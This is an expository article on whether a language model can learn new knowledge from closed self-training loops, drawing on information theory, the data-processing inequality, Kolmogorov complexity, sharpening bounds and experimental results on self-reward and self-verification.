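# Can a Model Learn Something New by Training Only on Its Own Outputs?

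## What a closed self-training loop is and what "new knowledge" can mean

Self-training is a way of improving a language model with text that the same model has written. The model answers many questions, some procedure picks out the better answers, and further training makes answers of that kind more likely. Part of the appeal is avoiding the cost of human feedback. Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Training* that one mathematics dataset took about 800,000 human judgements on single steps of solutions. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that human feedback may stop being informative once a model matches the people giving it. Whether a model can learn anything this way that it lacked before, with nothing coming in from outside, depends on what "outside" and "lacked" mean.

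### The model and the loop

A language model is a program that, given a prompt, assigns a probability to every possible response. It works through a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

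Software usually produces an answer by drawing tokens at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can give different responses. A setting called temperature controls the spread of the probabilities. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and at a high one it picks less likely tokens more often.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers set by an initial round of training on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training on a chosen set of prompts and responses. It adjusts the parameters to make those responses more probable, which also shifts the probabilities of other responses, including answers to questions not in the set.

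A self-training loop puts these pieces together in four steps:

1. Generate: draw several responses from the model for each of many prompts.
2. Score: give each response a number that stands for its quality.
3. Select: keep the responses with high scores, or give them more weight.
4. Train: fine-tune the model on the selection, then start again with the new model.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran a simple version of this loop on competition mathematics and programming problems. Their model wrote many solutions to each problem. Each solution was scored 1 if correct and 0 if not, and only those that scored 1 were used for fine-tuning. In every round they went back to the original model and fine-tuned it on the newest batch, to limit how far it drifted.

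Methods differ most in how they score responses. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several options: checking the final answer against a known one, checking the response against written principles, taking a majority vote among the model's own answers, and having the model act as judge. The last two can be forms of self-reward, a score computed only from the model that produced the response. With a majority vote, if six out of ten attempts end in "12", training treats "12" as correct, whether or not it is. The simplest self-reward, analysed in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024), is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own response.

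*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes selection and training as a single reweighting step. The target for the next model is the current model's probability for each response, multiplied by a weight that depends on the response's score, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a model gives a right answer probability 0.2 and a wrong one 0.8, and their scores translate into weights of 1 and 0.25. Both products are 0.2, so the next model should give each answer half the time. Throwing responses away is the special case where every weight is 1 or 0. Song and colleagues note that the method needs varied responses, because reweighting changes nothing if the model always returns the same response to a prompt.

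### When a loop counts as closed

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) gives the strictest definition of a closed loop. A loop is closed if everything after the starting model comes only from that model and random numbers unrelated to the task. It is no longer closed if it receives an external signal, such as fresh human text, feedback from running a program, or a judge that stays fixed while the model changes.

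By that standard, Singh and colleagues ran an open loop, since people had written the problems and the correctness score came from outside the model. Replacing the known answers with a majority vote only partly closes the loop, because someone still chose the questions, and that choice influences what the model can learn.

Sick and colleagues come much closer to a closed loop. Their model receives only the name of a topic, such as "Abstract Algebra", and writes a question, a line of reasoning and a candidate answer. It must then reach the same answer again without seeing its earlier reasoning, and once more after rewording the question. The procedure discards questions that the model already answers the same way every time. In training, a slowly updated copy of the model sees the reasoning and the answer. The model being trained sees only the question and learns to match the copy's token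 probabilities. This raised the score of a small model, Gemma 4 E2B, by 10.2 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of academic subjects. People still supplied the topic names (category labels from the field, where available), the wording of the prompts and the rules of the filters. This is far less than a set of worked answers, but it still counts as outside input.

Other writers use "closed" more loosely. Yang and colleagues call a cycle closed-loop if it runs without continuing human involvement, even when separate teacher models or checkers take part. Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, say the purest form of self-improvement has no stronger model and no subject-specific checking signal, yet in their experiments the model rephrases documents that people wrote. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors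 Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) treats a loop as closed when its training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from one family of models, with no independent signal of correctness.

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, draws the boundary in yet another place. His closed system has no inputs or outputs, and an outside observer measures the model's performance but cannot influence it. A researcher who stops a run at its best-scoring round breaks this condition, because the observer's measurements then affect the result. Schaul's main example includes a proof checker inside the system, whereas Li and colleagues would count the same checker as an external signal. Some of the disagreement about what closed loops can do comes from this difference in definition.

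### The coin and the number 8,051

Two questions help to separate the things that "new knowledge" might mean.

Someone tosses a fair coin inside a box and seals the box without looking. No trace of the result enters any training data. Whether the coin landed heads or tails is a contingent fact. It could have been otherwise, and finding it out takes an observation.

The other question is older. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls a school mathematics contest, around 1960, that gave him five minutes to factor 8,051. He was good at arithmetic and could have tried every possible divisor up to about 90 in the time. He looked for a trick instead, started dividing too late, and missed the problem. The trick is that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Plain division would have got there too, at the twenty-third prime. This is a derivable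 fact, since rules that Pomerance already knew settled the answer before he sat down. The counterpart is a model that can do arithmetic but has never seen these factors. (Most real models probably have seen them, given that Pomerance's article is on the web.)

A model that fails on a question may lack the answer in one of three ways. The answer is absent if nothing in the model bears on it, as with the coin. It is underived if what the model has implies the answer but no computation has worked it out yet. It is unreliable if the model produces the answer in some attempts but usually gives something else. The factors of 8,051 are underived for a model that has never reached them, and unreliable for one that produces 83 × 97 once in two hundred tries.

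From outside, all of these look like a wrong answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to tell missing facts from inaccessible ones, using 2,150 facts drawn from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model may be able to name the club where the band Oasis played its first concert but fail to name the band when asked about the club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25 to 33% without intermediate reasoning. Developers tend to give Wikipedia priority in training, so the stored share is presumably lower for obscure material.

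A model can know an answer that it almost never produces. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as knowing a fact to the extent that some score taken from the model ranks correct answers above plausible wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three mid-sized models, and trained a simple classifier to predict from the models' internal activity whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. A loop that can only select among the model's responses would have had no correct answer to select in those cases. The classifier learned from labelled examples, so finding these answers took some outside information.

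### Measuring what a model lacks

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a quantity with several possible values, it is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of each value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0 bits.

Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If a witness peeks into the box and reports the toss correctly nine times in ten, the report reduces uncertainty about the toss from 1 bit to about 0.47, so it carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. The model's parameters carry 0 bits about it. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no processing of data can increase the data's mutual information with its source.

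These measures treat the two questions very differently. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, in the theory Claude Shannon published in 1948, only things that could have turned out otherwise carry information. The factors of 8,051 are fixed, so their entropy is zero and finding them provides no information. By this measure, Pomerance already had all the information he needed when he ran out of time in 1960.

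A verifier is a procedure that judges whether an output is correct. One multiplication can verify a proposed factorization of 8,051, while finding the factors can take up to twenty-three divisions. The only way to verify a claim about the coin is to open the box. Programs fall between these cases, since a set of tests catches many errors but can miss some. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) checked a model called Codex on 164 hand-written programming problems, with an average of 7.7 tests for each.

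The same work made pass@k a standard measure. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. One of the Codex problems had a pass@1 of 0.5%, which gives a pass@100 of about 39%. Over the whole set, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred, so it could solve many of the problems it missed on one attempt, but not reliably.

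Finding a correct answer among a model's attempts depends on the score used to choose between them. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt. When Chen and colleagues drew a hundred attempts per problem and kept whichever passed the tests, it solved 77.5%. When they instead kept the attempt to which the model itself gave the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%, a much smaller improvement over a single attempt.

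A high pass@k can also mean very little, because ten random guesses at the sealed coin will include the right side with probability 99.9%.

Self-training doesn't make the model any better at the coin question, but it can help it factor 8,051. Suppose the model answers "heads" in 52 attempts out of 100. The majority vote picks heads, training makes heads more likely, and after a few rounds the model always answers "heads". The entropy of its answers has fallen from almost 1 bit to 0, but their mutual information with the coin is still 0, and the model is still right with probability one half. For 8,051, suppose one attempt in two hundred gives 83 × 97. The model checks each pair it proposed by multiplying the factors, and if it multiplies correctly, it keeps only that pair. After training, it gives the answer on the first attempt. Nobody supplied that answer, though a person did pose the question,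 which the model would have to do itself in a strictly closed loop.

Researchers disagree about what the second outcome consists of and how far it extends. Li and colleagues hold that a closed loop can at best preserve the information a model has about its task, and in practice will lose some. Huang and colleagues hold that self-training creates no information, but can teach a model to readily give answers that it can recognise as good with little computation but could otherwise produce only with a great deal of it. They call this effect sharpening. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that making a model's answers to different questions consistent with each other can make them more accurate, because the initial training already contains the needed signal. Finzi and colleagues make the strongest claim, that for a learner with limited computing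 power, computation can create information that was not there before.

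## The argument that a closed loop cannot gain information

The argument against closed loops rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing data cannot add information about its source. For example, a person who hears about an event only from a witness cannot know more about it than the witness did, however long they study the testimony. Li and colleagues treat each round of self-training as another retelling.

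### The inequality and its proof

Take three uncertain quantities X, Y and Z. Y depends on X, and Z depends on Y and perhaps on some unrelated randomness, so that for anyone who knows Y, X makes no further difference to Z. Statisticians call this a Markov chain and write it X → Y → Z. With the sealed coin, X is the toss, Y is the report of a witness who peeked, and Z is the note that a clerk makes of the report. The data-processing inequality is

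I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The clerk's note cannot carry more information about the toss than the witness's report did.

The proof needs one more definition. The conditional mutual information I(X;Z | Y) is the average number of bits by which Z reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Y. It is never negative. There are two ways to add up the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X, depending on which of them comes first:

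I(X; Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z | Y)

I(X; Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y | Z)

In a Markov chain, I(X;Z | Y) is zero because Z adds no information about X once Y is known. Setting the two lines equal gives I(X;Z) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y | Z). Since the last term is never negative, I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). The last term is the amount of information lost, which is what the witness's report would still add about X for someone who has only the clerk's note. If the clerk copies the report word for word, the loss is zero.

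The proof applies to any step from Y to Z, whether it is photocopying or a year of computation on a supercomputer.

### From one training run to a loop

Li and colleagues first apply the inequality to ordinary training. X is the source of whatever the model should learn, such as the process that determines which answers are right. D is the training data, Z is the trained model's parameters, and R is all the random choices made during training, such as the starting values and the order of the examples. If training uses only D and R, and R is independent of X, then X → D → Z is a Markov chain. The inequality then implies that the model cannot contain more information about X than its training data did.

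In a closed loop the model after t rounds, Z_t, writes synthetic data, and training on those data produces the next model:

X → Z_t → synthetic data → Z_{t+1}

The same theorem gives I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) for every round, so a round can at best preserve the information about X. Li and colleagues expect real loops to lose some, because a finite sample of text misses part of what the model holds and training is never perfect. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* includes a short proof that, if nothing selects among the outputs, a successor trained to match its predecessor's text with unlimited samples and perfect optimisation ends up as an exact copy.

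This chain describes a loop that trains each new model purely on its predecessor's text. Most loops fine-tune instead, so the new model also inherits the old one's parameters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, cover that case. They write P_t for the parameters and Q_t for the generated data, and let the update use both:

X → P_t → (P_t, Q_t) → P_{t+1}

Q_t comes from P_t and unrelated noise, so the pair carries exactly as much information about X as P_t does alone. It follows that neither the generated data nor the next model can carry more than P_t:

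max{ I(Q_t;X), I(P_{t+1};X) } ≤ I(P_t;X)

Wang and colleagues call this Generative Containment. The bound holds for any method of generating data and training on them, including rewarding the model for its own confidence or having one copy of the model set questions for another.

Some loops go back to an earlier model, as Singh and colleagues did when they restarted every round from the original one. In a closed version of that procedure, a restart can recover information that the previous round lost, but it cannot add any that the original model lacked.

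Random sampling gives a loop candidates to choose from, but the information about which to choose has to come from the model or from outside. A model sampled at high temperature produces sentences that nobody has written before, and some of them may be both true and new to it. However, if the model makes a thousand guesses about the sealed coin, about five hundred will be right, and nothing inside the loop distinguishes them from the others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates a similar point with the Library of Babel, a fictional library that holds every possible 410-page book. The library contains the correct account of any event along with every incorrect one, and directions to the right book would be about as complex as the book itself.

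In a post on the blog dblalock, Davis Blalock gives selection a larger role, arguing that filtering lets generated data help despite the inequality. If a model sometimes produces every kind of text one wants, and a good filter discards the rest, then in Blalock's view the supply of good data is endless and the inequality is no longer the limit. But endless data does not mean endless information. Someone who knows the exact odds of a loaded die learns nothing more about them from another million rolls. Whether the loop stays closed also depends on where the filter gets its standard. In Blalock's clearest example, a computer ran the generated programs to see whether they worked, which opens the loop by Li and colleagues' definition. If the standard comes from the model, the bound also applies to the filter.

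### A noisy copy of one bit

Suppose X is the answer to a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely beforehand, and the model has stored the right one with probability 0.9. Like the witness who is right nine times in ten, it holds about 0.53 bits of information about X. The model now writes training text for a successor, and the whole step of writing and training passes on the stored answer correctly with probability 0.9. The successor is right if both steps went well or if two errors cancelled out:

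0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A source that is right with probability 0.82 holds about 0.32 bits. Further copies made in the same way continue the decline.

| Model in the chain | Chance of being right | Information about X (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 2nd | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 3rd | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 5th | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 10th | 0.55 | 0.01 |

A loop can avoid most of this loss. If the model writes its answer a thousand times, with independent slips, and the successor learns the most common version, the copy is almost perfect and the successor is right with probability very close to 0.9. The original one-in-ten chance of a wrong stored answer remains, because in that case most of the copies repeat the same mistake.

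So the inequality allows decay but doesn't require it. Li and colleagues illustrate the inequality with an example from their own unpublished work. They trained a model to judge whether chatbot replies met the user's requirements, which it had to infer, and then trained it repeatedly on its own verdicts. It accepted fewer replies in each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the replies stayed the same. This result is compatible with the inequality, but so is a judge whose standards never change, and the theorem doesn't explain why this one became harsher rather than more lenient.

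### The same limit for individual strings

Kolmogorov complexity can describe a single fixed object, such as one particular proof, which Shannon's measures cannot. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that prints it can't be much shorter than the record itself.

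Processing adds little to this quantity. For any computable procedure f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The reason is simple: a program that prints x, followed by a program that carries out f, makes a program that prints f(x).

A version of mutual information for individual strings is closer to what the argument needs. The algorithmic mutual information I(x:y) is the number of bits by which the shortest program for y shrinks when the shortest program for x is available to it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, credit Leonid Levin with the discovery that processing cannot increase this quantity either, beyond a small allowance:

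I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + K(f) + c

Random processing can do better only by luck. The chance of gaining d bits shrinks in proportion to 2⁻ᵈ, so the chance of gaining 20 bits is on the order of one in a million. Levin comments in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), the online edition of a 1984 paper, that "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!"

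For a self-training loop, x is the starting model and f is the entire loop, including the training code and any fixed prompts. K(f) therefore includes whatever the designers built in. A prompt that revealed how the coin had landed would add one bit. Running the loop for longer hardly increases K(f), because every round uses the same code. Specifying a million rounds adds only the number one million, which takes a few dozen bits at most. The code itself may take many thousands of bits, far more than a single coin toss, so the algorithmic bound is loose for any one fact and is informative only about large bodies of knowledge.

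Ebtekar and colleagues recently proved a version of the result in which no short program can create information, even with random numbers. They apply it to an engineer building an AI system. She can give the system access to everything she has, and some of it may help the system predict things she never thought about, but she cannot create further useful information.

### More right answers from the same information

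For Shannon's version of the bound to apply to a loop, the following has to hold:

- X is uncertain, so that there is something to have information about.
- Nothing that depends on X enters after the starting model. If an external signal does enter, the ceiling rises by however much it reveals about X beyond what the model already holds.
- The random numbers are unrelated to X.

A loop can meet all these conditions and still produce a model that gets more answers right. Suppose a model has stored answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each stored answer is right with probability 0.9, as in the example above. Suppose also that the model is unreliable in expressing them. On any single attempt, it gives its stored answer with probability 0.6 and the opposite with probability 0.4. Its chance of being right on one attempt is then

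0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

The model now answers each question a thousand times and is trained to give its majority answer straight away. The majority almost always matches the stored answer, so the share of right answers rises from 58% to about 90%. The parameters hold no more information than the roughly 531 bits they held before the loop began, because they already favoured one answer to each question. Mutual information depends on what someone could work out from the parameters, even if the model's answers on a test don't reflect it.

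Information limits accuracy. If a yes-or-no question has equally likely answers, a model with 0.53 bits of information about the answer can be right at most nine times in ten, whatever method it uses. The loop in this example reaches that limit and improves no further. The theorem does not determine how far below its limit a real model starts.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues show that accuracy is only loosely connected to the bound. In R-Zero, a method they ran that is close to a closed loop, one copy of the model writes mathematics questions and another learns from the majority answers. It raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on seven mathematics tests from 42.6% to 48.9%. In longer runs, every method they tried peaked and then declined. The closed-loop ceiling cannot explain every decline, because one of these runs used an open loop, in which the model's answers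 were graded against known correct ones. Its accuracy on held-out problems still fell from 43.0% in the fourth round to 28.9% in the fifteenth. Wang and colleagues accept that their bound does not describe how a loop uses up its information or when it runs out, and they track that with a separate measure.

### Computing power and answers that are already fixed

The inequality also counts information as present whether or not any real learner could extract it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* has a neat example. A row of n digits contains a single 1, at a random position, and zeros everywhere else. The row determines the position completely, so it carries log₂ n bits about it. A learner that has time to read only the first b digits gets, on average,

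log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

bits. For a row of 1,024 digits the full amount is 10 bits. A learner that reads half the row gets 5.5 of them: half the time it finds the 1 and learns everything, and otherwise it learns only that the 1 is in the other half. If it reads on to the end, it gets all 10. The row has not changed and nothing has come in from outside, yet the learner has found out where the 1 is. The data-processing inequality holds throughout, because its ceiling was 10 bits from the start. An introductory text, *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), makes a similar allowance. Processing can make a calculation feasible or reduce the effect of noise, even though it is no substitute for having enough relevant data.

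The factors of 8,051 have zero entropy, so their mutual information with any model is also zero. The inequality therefore reduces to 0 ≤ 0 in every round, whether or not the model can factor the number.

Drawing the number at random, so that its factors are uncertain beforehand, doesn't rescue the argument. The question has to include the number, and once the number is known, its factors are no longer uncertain, so the model lacks only the result of a calculation.

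Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't account for computing time, because it measures only the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A short program for trial division turns 8,051 into 83 × 97, so the factors add almost nothing to the complexity of the number. The same program would factor a 600-digit number, but if that number were the product of two primes of similar size, the program would have to run for far longer than the age of the universe.

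Finzi and colleagues regard this as a defect in the measures. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, so both theories seem to imply that the trained network has learned next to nothing. Li and colleagues could fairly reply that the rules provide an external signal by determining who wins. But the rules of chess fit on a page or two, and the amount of information in them does not explain how well the trained network plays.

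The bound does apply to some of mathematics. No program can list exactly the true statements of arithmetic, and *Forbidden Information* proposes that all the mathematical publications in the world, taken as one long sequence, contain little information about that list. Theorems support this postulate, but it cannot itself be proved. It concerns the complete list, so a search can still find any particular theorem that has a proof.

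### The conclusion that survives

For the sealed coin, the argument has no exceptions. The starting model has 0 bits of information about the toss, so every later model also has 0 bits. A direct calculation gives the same result. Whatever the loop does, the final model answers "heads" with some probability q that doesn't depend on how the coin landed. It is right with probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which is one half for every q, so more computing power can change q but can't make the model more accurate.

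If the coin is biased, a closed loop can still improve the score a little. Suppose the coin lands heads eight times in ten, and the model has learned to guess "heads" at the same rate. It is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. If training on the majority vote of its own answers teaches it to answer "heads" every time, that probability rises to 0.8. The model still has no information about this particular toss, so further training in a closed loop cannot take it past 0.8.

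Many contingent facts, unlike the one about the coin, follow from other things the model has learned. If the training text gives one sister's year of birth and mentions that the other is three years younger, a loop can work out the second year and teach it to the model. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same distinction on a larger scale. They argue that a learner in 1960 with unlimited computing power could in principle have derived much of today's machine-learning code, since people arrived at it by mathematical reasoning and tests on old data. Even Plato might have found the transformer, the network design behind current language models. But no such learner could have derived the unpredictable events in later politics and culture, or the readings of telescopes not yet built.

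The theorem therefore establishes that a closed loop cannot produce a model that answers questions about the world better, on average, than a reasoner with unlimited computing power could answer them from the starting model alone. If the starting model contains nothing that bears on a fact, the reasoner can only guess according to the odds, and the loop can do no better. If it does contain something relevant, the loop may improve the model's answers until they are as good as the reasoner's. Li and colleagues are therefore right that closed loops can at best preserve information. Their further claim, that the inequality predicts collapse, needs two extra premises: that each round loses a substantial amount of information, and that this loss outweighs whatever the model gains by making better use of the rest.

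## The argument that self-training brings out knowledge the model already holds

A model can perform well below what its information allows. Sharpening, the effect that Huang and colleagues describe, can bring its performance closer to that limit through computation.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.4 and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1. If we draw ten answers and keep the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, we get the right answer whenever it appears at least once, which happens with probability 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. If fine-tuning then teaches the model to give the selected answer straight away, a single attempt becomes as accurate as selecting from ten. Doing the computation once, during training, so that later runs need not repeat it is called amortization.

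### Easy to score, hard to find

Huang and colleagues write π_base(y | x) for the probability that the starting model gives to response y on prompt x, so the log-probability self-reward is

r_self(y | x) = log π_base(y | x)

Taking the logarithm turns the product of a response's token probabilities into a sum without changing how responses rank. The response's score is then the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, which the model can compute in a single pass.

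Finding the response with the highest score is hard because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Greedy decoding is a shortcut that takes the most likely token at every step, but it can miss the highest-scoring response. Suppose a response begins with A (probability 0.4) or B (0.6). Only one continuation can follow A, while three equally likely ones can follow B. Greedy decoding starts with B and produces a response of probability 0.2, although the response that starts with A has probability 0.4.

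Huang and colleagues prove that finding a model's most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast solution. Their proof uses max-cut, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. They construct a simple language model that assigns each node to a group by a fair coin toss, one token per node, and then writes two closing tokens whose probabilities depend on how many links run between the groups. The most likely full response gives the best division. Scoring a proposed division is quick, but for a network of 100 nodes every response has a probability below 10⁻³⁰, so random sampling will almost never find the best one.

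### Two ways to train on a self-reward

The more direct method, best-of-N sampling with fine-tuning, is the usual loop with log-probability as the score. It draws N responses to each of n prompts from the starting model, keeps the most likely response to each prompt, and fine-tunes the model on the responses it kept.

Selection matters because training on unselected samples does not change the model on average, as *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) shows. In practice, models often become more confident even without selection, which the paper traces to training on the same responses twice and leaving out unlikely tokens during sampling. When the experiments avoided both, the model's entropy stayed flat.

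The other method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn a higher average reward, here with a penalty for moving away from the starting point. It looks for the model π that maximizes

E[r_self(y | x)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_base)

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(y | x)/π_base(y | x). It is zero if the model has not moved. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. By a standard result, the optimum reweights each response by a factor of exp(r_self/β). Since r_self is log π_base, that factor equals π_base raised to the power 1/β, and so

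π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". In the example with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, setting β = 1 squares them. The right answer then has weight 0.16 against 0.06 for the six wrong ones together, or 73%. With β = 1/3 the exponent is four and the right answer gets 98%. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the likeliest response.

Huang and colleagues analyse a version that trains on pairs of responses. It needs only two samples per prompt, but their guarantee requires the most likely response to be more likely than the second by a clear margin. Best-of-N has no such requirement, because it picks the most likely response in the batch however small the difference.

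### How many samples sharpening takes

Write y*(x) for the starting model's likeliest response to x. A trained model π̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

P[π̂(y*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ] ≥ 1 − ε

where the outer probability runs over prompts. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.4, for example, the trained model has to give y* at least 60% on at least 95% of prompts.

A δ below one half is enough, because greedy decoding always finds a response whose probability exceeds one half. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. None of these can exceed one, so each must be above one half for the product to be above one half. The response's next token is therefore the most probable one at every step, and greedy decoding picks it.

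The cost of getting there depends on coverage, which Huang and colleagues measure as

C = E[1/π_base(y*(x) | x)]

For a single prompt, 1/π_base(y* | x) is the average number of draws needed to get y*, which is 2.5 when y* has probability 0.4. C is the average of this number over all prompts, and the prompts where y* is unlikely dominate it. If y* has probability 0.5 on half of the prompts and 0.001 on the rest, C is 501.

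Their lower bound applies to any method that learns about the starting model only by drawing responses and reading off their probabilities. For the hardest collection of models, such a method needs a total number of responses m of at least the order of

C × log|Π| / (ε² × (1 + log(C/ε)))

where |Π| is the number of models that training can choose among. Best-of-N with fine-tuning succeeds, except with a small probability ρ, if m is of the order of

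C × log(|Π|/ρ) × log(1/δ) / (δ × ε²)

For a fixed δ the two expressions agree up to logarithmic factors, so no method of this kind can do much better in general, though some can in particular circumstances. If a method stops drawing responses to a prompt once a sufficiently probable one has appeared, the number of draws needed grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². In some simple classes of model, the score of one response also gives information about the scores of others, so a reinforcement-learning method that deliberately tries unusual responses can succeed even when C is enormous.

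The theorems fit short answers better than long ones. If the most likely response has 500 tokens with an average probability of about 0.9 each, its total probability is about 10⁻²³, and no realistic number of samples will include it. Huang and colleagues relax the target to responses nearly as probable as the most likely one, which greatly weakens the coverage requirement. Even so, with a few dozen samples of a long solution, best-of-N only finds a response that is more likely than usual.

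Factoring 8,051 shows why the choice of score matters as much as coverage. A model that proposes 83 × 97 once in 200 attempts needs about 920 attempts to have a 99% chance of proposing it at least once. Multiplying out each proposal would then identify the correct one, but choosing the proposal with the highest log-probability would work only if no wrong proposal was more probable.

### When the likeliest answer is wrong

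Now suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.4, the right one 0.3, and three other wrong ones 0.1 each. Choosing the most likely of N samples gives the right answer only if the samples include it and don't include the 0.4 answer, which has probability 0.6ᴺ − 0.3ᴺ. That is 30% for one sample, 19% for three and 0.6% for ten. Fine-tuning on the selected answers would make the model confident in the wrong answer.

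A test set usually contains both kinds of question. If at least a third are like the first example and the rest are like this one, best-of-ten still raises the average score, even though it leaves the model almost never answering the rest correctly. An improved average can therefore hide questions that the model used to answer correctly now and then but no longer does.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give an exact condition for the version with powers. Let α be the exponent, equal to 1 + 1/β, and let R(α) be the expected accuracy when responses come from the distribution proportional to π_base^α. Then

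dR/dα = Cov(correctness, log π_base)

with the covariance taken under the sharpened distribution. Accuracy rises with more sharpening exactly as long as the right responses are likelier than the average response. In the bad example this holds at first. Squaring the probabilities lifts the right answer from 30% to 32%, because it takes weight away from the three unlikely wrong answers. At the fourth power the right answer is down to 24%, and it goes on falling towards zero.

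Tomihari and Sato ran a control that also supports this argument. They sharpened a network with random parameters, which raised the average log-probability of its outputs from −13.4 to −12.4 per token, but the network still solved none of the mathematics problems.

The theory does not guarantee that a model's most likely response is a good one. Huang and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, and in the combinations of model and task they examined, correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones.

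The log-probability of a whole response also favours short responses, since every extra token lowers it. A 20-token answer with probability 0.8 per token scores far higher than a careful 200-token solution with probability 0.95 per token. Dividing by the length removes this bias.

### Where models check better than they generate

A self-reward can also come from the model's judgement of its own work. This may draw on knowledge that the log-probability doesn't reflect, since judging a solution is a different task from writing one. Song and colleagues measure the benefit with the generation–verification gap, which is the accuracy of the model's responses after they are reweighted by its own judgements, minus their accuracy before.

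One study drew 128 responses per question from each of several families of models and measured the gap in accuracy between the responses a model judged best and all its responses. On school mathematics, the smallest models solved some of the problems, but their gap was zero or negative under nearly every way of asking for a judgement. For larger models, the gap was positive when the model had to justify its verdict in writing. Measured relative to the room left for improvement, it grew steadily with pretraining compute.

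Checking a completed Sudoku grid is far easier than filling one in, but it can still be beyond a given model. On small four-by-four puzzles, only the largest models benefited from filtering their answers by their own judgement. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised that by 17 percentage points, while the 7B version gained nothing.

On trivia questions the gap was below one percentage point for all four sizes of Qwen-2. Song and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a fact was either in a model's training data or it wasn't, so checking adds little. But when Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (*The Future of Facts*, 2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist, the models learned to recognize a correct statement before they could produce the answer. Later training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition.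 GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, and the gap depended on how widely the facts had been covered.

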